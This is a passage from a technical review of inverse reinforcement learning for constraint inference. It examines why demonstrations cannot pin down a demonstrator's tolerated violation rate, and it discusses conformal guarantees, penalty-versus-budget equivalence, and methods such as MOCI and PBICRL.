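| Belief over constraints | Probability that the true constraint is one that the planned path satisfies | The prior, the assumed shape, known dynamics and approximately optimal demonstrations |

None of these settings specifies how often the robot may violate a constraint. Chou and colleagues call their plans "chance-constrained", but their robots' motion is not random. If a plan is safe with probability 0.9 and the robot follows it 100 times in the same room, it will hit the obstacle every time or never. The 10% chance of a collision comes from the learner's uncertainty about the room. Over many rooms with different hidden obstacles, about nine in ten such plans would be safe, if the prior or the kernel describes those rooms well.

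### Guarantees that don't need a prior

Conformal prediction can set a cut-off without a prior or a kernel. It assumes only that past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. Suppose a program gives each state a danger score and the user has 19 examples of unsafe states. If the program flags every state that scores at least as high as the lowest of the 19, it will miss the next unsafe state with probability at most 1 in 20. This limit holds even if the scores are poor, though poor scores cause more false alarms.

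*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies this idea to robots that learn from occasional human feedback. Feedback can include examples of unsafe behaviour, which good demonstrations lack. With 19 demonstrations, the same calculation can show that the program will wrongly reject the next demonstration at most 5% of the time. It does not limit how often the program accepts unsafe behaviour, which is the limit a user worried about danger needs.

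A new task also breaks the assumption of exchangeability. Unsafe states from a quiet road are not interchangeable with those from a busy one, so the guarantee no longer holds when the user moves the robot from one to the other. To restore it, the user would need new examples of unsafe behaviour from the busy road, which learning from demonstrations is supposed to make unnecessary.

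## What can demonstrations not reveal about the tolerated violation rate?

Gaurav's methods learn a cost only after someone has chosen the budget b and the satisfaction level δ. Even unlimited demonstrations often aren't enough to learn δ as well, because several combinations of cost, budget and tolerance lead to the same behaviour.

### What unlimited recordings leave open

Some of this ambiguity is harmless, such as being able to scale the cost and the budget by the same factor. A chance constraint leaves even more open because it depends only on which runs go over budget. With a budget of 20, runs that cost 3 and 19 are equally acceptable, so the observer can't learn their relative costs. Neither ambiguity changes the share of runs over budget or the tolerance.

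The ambiguity between a limit and the tolerance for breaking it matters. Suppose a camera records one driver's speed on thousands of trips along a motorway. The speeds follow a bell curve with an average of 96 km/h and a standard deviation of 14.7 km/h, so the driver exceeds 120 km/h on 5% of trips and 130 km/h on 1%. One observer concludes that the driver's limit is 120 km/h and that the driver accepts breaking it 5% of the time, while another concludes that the limit is 130 km/h and the accepted rate is 1%. Both conclusions fit the recordings equally well, as do a limit of 108 km/h with a rate of 20% and a limit of 141 km/h with a rate of 0.1%.

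Counting can't distinguish these explanations, so the observer has to look at the reward the driver gave up. Assume the driver wants the highest possible average speed. If the driver can only shift the whole bell curve up or down, both limits permit an average of at most 96 km/h. Two drivers with these limits would then always behave identically on this road.

Suppose there is also a second road of the same length, where the driver would average 115 km/h in dense traffic, with a standard deviation of only 5 km/h. On that road the driver would exceed 120 km/h on 16% of trips but 130 km/h on only about one trip in 700. A driver with a limit of 130 km/h and a tolerance of 1% would take it, because it is faster and permitted. If our driver knows about the road and never uses it, the second explanation is wrong.

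A third road could rule out the first explanation. Suppose its traffic usually moves at 100 km/h but moves at 140 on one day in 25. The average is 101.6, again better than 96. The driver would exceed both 120 and 130 on 4% of trips, which a tolerance of 5% permits and a tolerance of 1% does not. So the task has to offer the observer alternatives whose distributions have differently shaped tails.

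Researchers met the same problem with real drivers when they built a test set from the HighD recordings. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that they considered speed limits of 30, 35 and 40 m/s (108, 126 and 144 km/h). Many cars were already above 35 m/s when the recording began, so a simulated car that took over from one of them broke that limit at once. The researchers chose 40 m/s because an agent could learn to respect that limit while still earning reward. That is a sensible way to build a test, but it is not evidence that the drivers had a limit of 144 km/h in mind.

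The same paper shows that behaviour only loosely determines a constraint, even in a small world without this complication. On four 7 × 7 gridworlds, most of the methods learned a policy that matched the demonstrator's well, but the constraints they recovered differed greatly from the true ones and in most cases forbade too much.

### When the limit does not bind

A limit binds if the demonstrator would get more reward without it. When a limit doesn't bind, demonstrations give only a lower bound on the tolerated violation rate. Suppose the observer knows that the speed limit is 120, and the driver would choose to average 96 even without it, exceeding 120 on 5% of trips. The driver might tolerate a violation rate of 5% or 50%, or might not care about the limit at all.

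As with the one-step threshold ψ, demonstrations can leave a range of possible tolerated rates if the demonstrator has few options, even when the limit is binding. Suppose a slow route leads to a violation on 1% of trips and a quick route on 8%, and the driver tolerates 5%. A driver who sticks to one route has to take the slow one, and any tolerance from 1% to just below 8% explains that choice. If the driver instead picked a route at random each day and took the quick one four times in seven, the violation rate would be exactly 5%. The standard theory of constrained decision processes permits such mixing, and a trained program may well do it, but few human drivers would.

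Some methods assume that the demonstrator acts at the limit. Zhang and colleagues train a network ĉ that should be at most 0 wherever the demonstrator went, with 0 marking the edge of the permitted region. Their training objective includes a penalty proportional to the size of ĉ on the demonstrated steps, which pulls ĉ towards 0 there. This favours constraints that place the demonstrator on the edge, so the method may infer too strict a limit for someone who stays well inside it out of habit.

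### What a learner infers from the wrong δ

Because the demonstrations don't determine δ, a user may well give the learner the wrong value. Suppose the driver's true limit is 120 with δ = 0.95, and the learner knows that the hidden constraint is a speed limit but not what the limit is. The learner must find a limit that the driver obeys on at least a share δ of trips, and that any faster way of driving would break too often. On the original road, this is the speed that the driver stays below on exactly a share δ of trips.

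The table shows the limit the learner infers for three values of δ. The last two columns show what happens when the learner drives each of two new cars as fast as its inferred constraint permits. One car holds its speed more steadily than the original driver (standard deviation 5 km/h), and the other less steadily (25 km/h).

| Assumed δ | Inferred limit | Trips above the true limit, steadier car | Trips above the true limit, less steady car |
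|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 108 km/h | 0.07% | 9.5% |
| 0.95 (correct) | 120 km/h | 5% | 5% |
| 0.99 | 130 km/h | 37% | 2.7% |

As in Gaurav's motorway experiment, a user who picks a high δ for safety ends up with a looser limit. In the original car this does no harm, because the higher limit and the lower tolerance for violations cancel out. In the steadier car, the learner can drive at an average of 118 km/h and almost never exceed 130, but it exceeds 120 on more than a third of its trips. In the less steady car, the assumed 0.99 makes the learner more cautious than the driver would want. So the user can't tell whether it is safer to guess δ too high or too low without knowing how the new car will differ from the old one.

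If a violation is a yes-or-no event, with no numerical limit for the learner to adjust, a wrong δ distorts the learned cost much as a wrong α does in UAICRL. Suppose a demonstrator flies a drone along a route where it touches a wall on 5% of flights, and refuses a quicker route where it would touch the wall on 15%. A learner that assumes a tolerance of 20% would allow the quicker route, so it has to explain the refusal by assigning a cost to harmless air along that route. A learner that assumes a tolerance of 1% has to do the same, and also has to assign the wall a low cost to explain why the demonstrator accepts touching it on 5% of flights.

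### How many demonstrations does it take to measure a rate?

The problem is easier if the observer knows the limit and only has to estimate how often the demonstrator breaks it. Suppose the observer has 100 independent trips and none exceeds the limit. If the true rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once p is above about 3%. So the observer can be 95% confident that the driver exceeds the limit on at most about 3% of trips, but the rate could be anything up to that bound.

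If five of the 100 trips exceed the limit, the 95% confidence interval for the violation rate runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%, a sevenfold range. Five or more violations in 100 trips would occur only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 1.6%, and five or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time if it were 11.3%.

An observer needs many demonstrations to establish that a violation rate is low. Ruling out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 demonstrations without a violation, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes 2,995. Xu and Liu used 10 demonstrations for the simulated Half-Cheetah robot. Ten demonstrations without a violation rule out only rates above 26% at the same confidence.

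An observer who doesn't know the limit can't count violations, because a trip at 125 km/h breaks a limit of 120 but not one of 130. The observer has to estimate a point in the extreme tail of the speed distribution, where there is the least data. If a driver tolerates breaking the limit on 1% of trips and does so at that rate, 37% of records with 100 trips contain no trip above the true limit. The observer also has to work out which of the many possible pairs of limit and tolerance is right.

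There is a theoretical bound for the reverse problem, in which the learner knows the constraint and has to infer the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted combination of d known features, each no larger than R. They prove that the following number of sufficiently long demonstrations is enough for the learned policy to be within ε of the demonstrator's, as measured by the demonstrator's own objective, except with probability p:

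N = (32 R² / ε²) × log(2d / p)

With ten features, an error of a tenth of R and p = 0.05, this comes to about 19,000 demonstrations, and halving the error quadruples the number. Fewer may be enough in practice. But the bound concerns lost reward, and two constraints that produce the same behaviour lose the same reward, so a guarantee of this kind could not distinguish the limit of 120 from the limit of 130 in the original car.

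### Why did the demonstrator break the limit?

Suppose the observer knows that the limit is 120 and that the driver exceeds it on 5% of trips. That rate is the driver's tolerance only if the driver meant to accept it. The driver may be trying never to exceed 120 but occasionally forget to check the speedometer, in which case the tolerance is zero and the 5% is due to inattention.

The driver may also have misjudged the probabilities. Someone who accepts breaking the limit on only 1% of trips, but believes that their speed has a standard deviation of 10.4 km/h when it is really 14.7 km/h, will aim for an average of 96 km/h, which produces the same bell curve as before. The participants in Singh and colleagues' driving experiments did not know the probabilities and may have made similar mistakes.

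A program that imitates the driver should choose a different speed under each explanation. If it accepts a 5% violation rate, it should average 96 km/h. If it uses the true spread and accepts 1%, it should average 86 km/h. If the driver meant never to break the limit, the program should go slower still, since even one violation in 1,000 trips requires an average of 75 km/h. Subramanian and colleagues note that methods in this field commonly assume that demonstrators make no mistakes, and they list fallible demonstrators as a problem for future work.

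A third possibility is that the driver has no tolerated rate and instead weighs a penalty for each violation against the reward. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) takes this view, and its first example is someone who breaks the speed limit in an emergency. Each feature of the environment, such as the colour of a grid cell, has a penalty that is subtracted from the known reward. The learner raises a feature's penalty if its current model of the demonstrator encounters that feature more often than the real demonstrator does. Because the task reward is known, the learned penalties are in the same units as that reward.

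In their gridworlds, a straight step costs 4 and entering a constrained cell costs 50. A demonstrator who always chose the best route would therefore enter such a cell only if that saved at least 13 steps. This demonstrator would never break the constraint on purpose on a map where every detour is short, but would break it every time on a map with one long detour. The observed violation rate therefore depends on the map and isn't a property of the demonstrator. Some violations in their demonstrations are also accidents, since each action has a 10% chance of being replaced by a random one.

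Glazier and colleagues can also convert each penalty into a probability that the feature is constrained, based on how large the penalty is compared with the variation in the learned rewards. This probability describes the learner's confidence, not how often the demonstrator would accept a violation.

### When a penalty and a budget give the same behaviour

It can be impossible to tell from demonstrations whether the demonstrator faces a cap on average cost or a penalty for each unit of cost. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for every cap on average cost, some penalty per unit of cost leads to exactly the same policy. The result holds if some policy keeps the average cost strictly below the cap and the demonstrator's objective includes a term that makes the best policy unique, such as the entropy term in the maximum entropy model.

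In one of their examples, a maximum entropy agent chooses between two actions worth 0 and 2, and it may choose the second at most 75% of the time. Without the cap, it would choose the second action 88% of the time, so the cap holds it at 75%. An agent with no cap that receives a penalty of 0.9 for each use of the second action also chooses it 75% of the time. If the second action counts as a violation, the capped agent tolerates a violation rate of 75%, while the penalized agent has no tolerated rate.

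The agents behave differently when the reward changes. If the second action becomes worth 3, the capped agent still chooses it 75% of the time, but the penalized agent chooses it 89% of the time. If it becomes worth 1, the cap no longer binds, and the capped agent chooses it 73% of the time, compared with 52% for the penalized agent.

The observer also has to know the reward. If the second action's worth is unknown, a worth of 1.1 with no cap, 2 with the cap and 10 with the cap all predict the same 75%. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use the example to make this point. In unconstrained problems of this type, an observer can recover the reward except for adjustments that never affect the best policy. A binding constraint removes this guarantee, because raising the reward of whatever the constraint limits doesn't change the demonstrated behavior.

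The equivalence also covers chance constraints, because the probability of a violation is the average of a cost that is 1 when a run goes over budget and 0 otherwise. A single penalty for each run over budget can therefore have the same effect as a cap on the share of such runs, as long as the agent tracks its cost so far.

If the demonstrator's objective has no such term, the equivalence is weaker. Every policy that is optimal under the budget is still optimal under the right penalty, but other policies may be optimal under that penalty too. Suppose the quick route has a violation rate of 8%, the slow one has a rate of 1%, and the quick route saves seven minutes. The quick route adds 7 percentage points of risk, so a penalty worth 100 minutes per violation cancels the time saved. The driver is then indifferent between always taking the quick route, always taking the slow one, and any mixture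 of the two, so the penalty does not single out the mixture with a violation rate of 5%. At 99 minutes the driver always takes the quick route, and at 101 minutes the driver always takes the slow one.

An observer who only wants to reproduce the demonstrator's behavior in the same setting can therefore ignore the difference and learn a reward that already includes the penalty, but that reward may fail in other settings. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove, under similar conditions, that a learned reward carries over to every small change in the dynamics and to every budget only if it equals the true reward up to a constant. Without restrictions on the form of the reward, demonstrations from a single setting can't determine the true reward up to a constant in any problem with more than one state.

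### Recordings without violations, and with too many

Simulated experiments could avoid some of these difficulties, since the researchers know the true limit and can produce as many runs as they like. But the usual procedure removes the evidence about the violation rate before learning starts. For the robot tasks, Subramanian and colleagues kept only the runs in which their trained program obeyed the constraint. They took this procedure from earlier work, including *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where the researchers repeat the runs until they have enough without violations. The resulting data has a violation rate of zero, whether the program violated the constraint on 1% of its runs or on 40%.

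Applying this filter to the motorway example with a limit of 120 km/h removes one trip in 20. The remaining trips average 94 km/h, and their speeds cut off sharply at 120. An observer could locate the limit very accurately from this cutoff, but not from the full record. However, the observer would also conclude that the driver averages 94 and never exceeds 120, which no driver with the same spread of speeds could do. A learner that tries to match this imaginary driver has to slow down or break the rule it has learned.

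Filtering is reasonable when testing whether a method can find a hard limit. For a method that claims to handle tolerated violations, it would be better to keep every run and publish the share that broke the true constraint.

The benchmark also tests the opposite case, in which demonstrations violate the constraint. The researchers made the demonstrating program take random actions, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories contained a violation, and trained four methods on these data. On Half-Cheetah, the trained agents broke the constraint more often and earned less feasible reward as the share of violating demonstrations rose. GACL and the binary classifier worsened most. The maximum entropy method of Anwar and colleagues was the most robust, although its performance also dropped sharply at 80%. The researchers conclude that handling such demonstrations remains an open challenge.

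These violations are errors caused by random actions, so the test measures whether a learner can ignore bad data. As in the UAICRL experiments, the score would penalise a faithful copy of a demonstrator who accepted some violations on purpose. To test whether a method can learn a tolerance, researchers would need demonstrators trained with different tolerances and a score for how closely the agent's violation rate matches each one.

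Different sets of constraints can explain the same trajectories, so Papadopoulos and Vouros do not try to infer which constraint the demonstrator had in mind. Their method, SafeQIL, learns only a policy. It estimates how likely a state is to belong among the demonstrated ones and uses that likelihood as a measure of safety. In unfamiliar states, it caps the estimated value of each action at the value at the closest demonstrated state. This discourages the agent from taking high-reward shortcuts through those states. However, SafeQIL does not account for tolerated violations, so it will treat a forbidden state as safe if the demonstrator enters it often enough.

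### What would narrow the possibilities?

It would be most useful to also observe the same demonstrator under different amounts of randomness. Suppose the motorway driver switches to the steadier car, whose speed has a standard deviation of 5 km/h. With a limit of 120 km/h and a tolerance of 5%, the driver can average up to 112 km/h. With a limit of 130 km/h and a tolerance of 1%, the driver can average up to 118 km/h. The two explanations gave the same average speed in the old car, but they differ by 6 km/h in this one.

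The observer can even solve for both unknowns. If L is the limit, σ the standard deviation, and z the number of standard deviations that the driver keeps between the average speed and the limit, then

average speed = L − zσ

Each car gives one such equation. With averages of 96 and 112 km/h and standard deviations of 14.7 and 5 km/h, the two equations give a z of 1.65 and a limit of 120 km/h. A bell curve has 5% of its area more than 1.65 standard deviations above the mean, so the tolerance is 5%. With 100 trips in each car and known standard deviations, the observer could estimate the limit to within about 2 km/h, but could only narrow the tolerance to between 2.5% and 9%.

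This calculation assumes that the limit binds in both cars, that the driver knows how much each car's speed varies, and that the driver caps the violation rate rather than weighing a penalty for each violation. A third car would test these assumptions. Under a cap, the three average speeds should lie on a straight line when plotted against σ. Under a penalty, they generally would not.

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tested how robust methods are to randomness by adding noise to the robots' movements, with a standard deviation parameter of 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. The methods mostly held up until the noise reached about 0.1. Moderate noise even lowered the violation rate of two methods, apparently because it led them to learn stricter constraints. Each learner saw only one level of noise, so the experiments don't use the differences between levels as evidence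 about the tolerated violation rate.

Changing the reward also helps, as the agents with a cap of 75% and a penalty of 0.9 show. One way to get several rewards is to record people who want different things. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) use unlabelled demonstrations from such people in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*. Their method, MOCI, alternates between grouping the trajectories, estimating what each group wants, and adding forbidden states that make the demonstrations as a whole more likely.

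One test of MOCI used a 6 × 6 grid, with ten trajectories from a demonstrator who prefers grass and ten from one who prefers rocks. Neither may enter water. MOCI correctly inferred that the water cells were forbidden, but it also forbade several ordinary cells that neither demonstrator had any reason to visit. Demonstrators with different preferences visit more of the grid than a single demonstrator would, but these twenty trajectories still left some cells unvisited.

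MOCI can't yet learn a tolerance. Shah and colleagues assume hard constraints, and the method considers only states that no demonstrator ever entered, so if one person enters a state by mistake, the method rules it out as a constraint for everyone. The idea could extend to tolerated violations, though. If people in a hurry break a limit as often as others do, even though both groups would gain from breaking it more, this suggests a shared cap on the violation rate. If people in a hurry break it more often, it is more likely that everyone weighs a penalty for each violation against what they gain from it.

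Another source of information is a person's judgement of the demonstrations. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, ask a person to sort demonstrations into groups such as good, bad and very bad. Their method, PBICRL, looks for penalties under which a trajectory from a better group usually has the higher average reward. For a trajectory i from a better group and a trajectory j from a worse one, the probability that the person prefers i is

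P(i preferred to j) = exp(βRᵢ − m) / (exp(βRᵢ − m) + exp(βRⱼ))

Here Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the average rewards per step, including penalties, and β sets how consistently the person prefers higher reward. The new term is the margin m. With a larger m, Rᵢ has to exceed Rⱼ by more before the model predicts that the person will prefer i, so the learner has to separate the two groups more.

In a simple navigation task with 60 demonstrations per group, one region carried a penalty of 10 and another a penalty of 100. Without margins, the method identified both regions as constrained but underestimated how much worse the second was. The researchers then assumed that the person had described the gap between "bad" and "very bad" as about four times the gap between "good" and "bad". With margins tuned to reproduce this ratio, the estimated penalties were much closer to the true ones. The ratio came from the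 true rewards, so the test doesn't show how well people could supply it.

Papadimitriou and Brown also compared PBICRL with Gaurav and colleagues' method for expected constraints. Simulated robots received a penalty for running past a limit, set at 8 for Half-Cheetah and 10 for Ant. PBICRL got 100 good and 100 bad demonstrations, while the older method got 200 demonstrations that it treated as good, although some broke the constraint. The mean squared error in the location of the limit was 0.07 for PBICRL and 70 for the older method on Half-Cheetah, and 0.2 and 103 on Ant. Squared errors of 70 and 103 correspond to distances of about 8 and 10, so the older method placed the limit close to where the robots started. The labels probably explain much of this difference, since only PBICRL had information about which runs were bad.

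Sorted demonstrations can thus show where a limit lies and how serious a violation is. They don't show how often a violation would be acceptable, because the person judges one run at a time, and a single run either breaks the limit or doesn't. To infer a tolerated rate, a learner would need the person to compare batches of runs. The person might prefer 100 drone flights with five wall contacts to 100 slower flights with two, but reject any batch with ten contacts, however fast the flights were. The preference could be explained by a penalty for each contact, but repeated rejections at ever higher speeds would be evidence of a cap between five and ten contacts per 100 flights.
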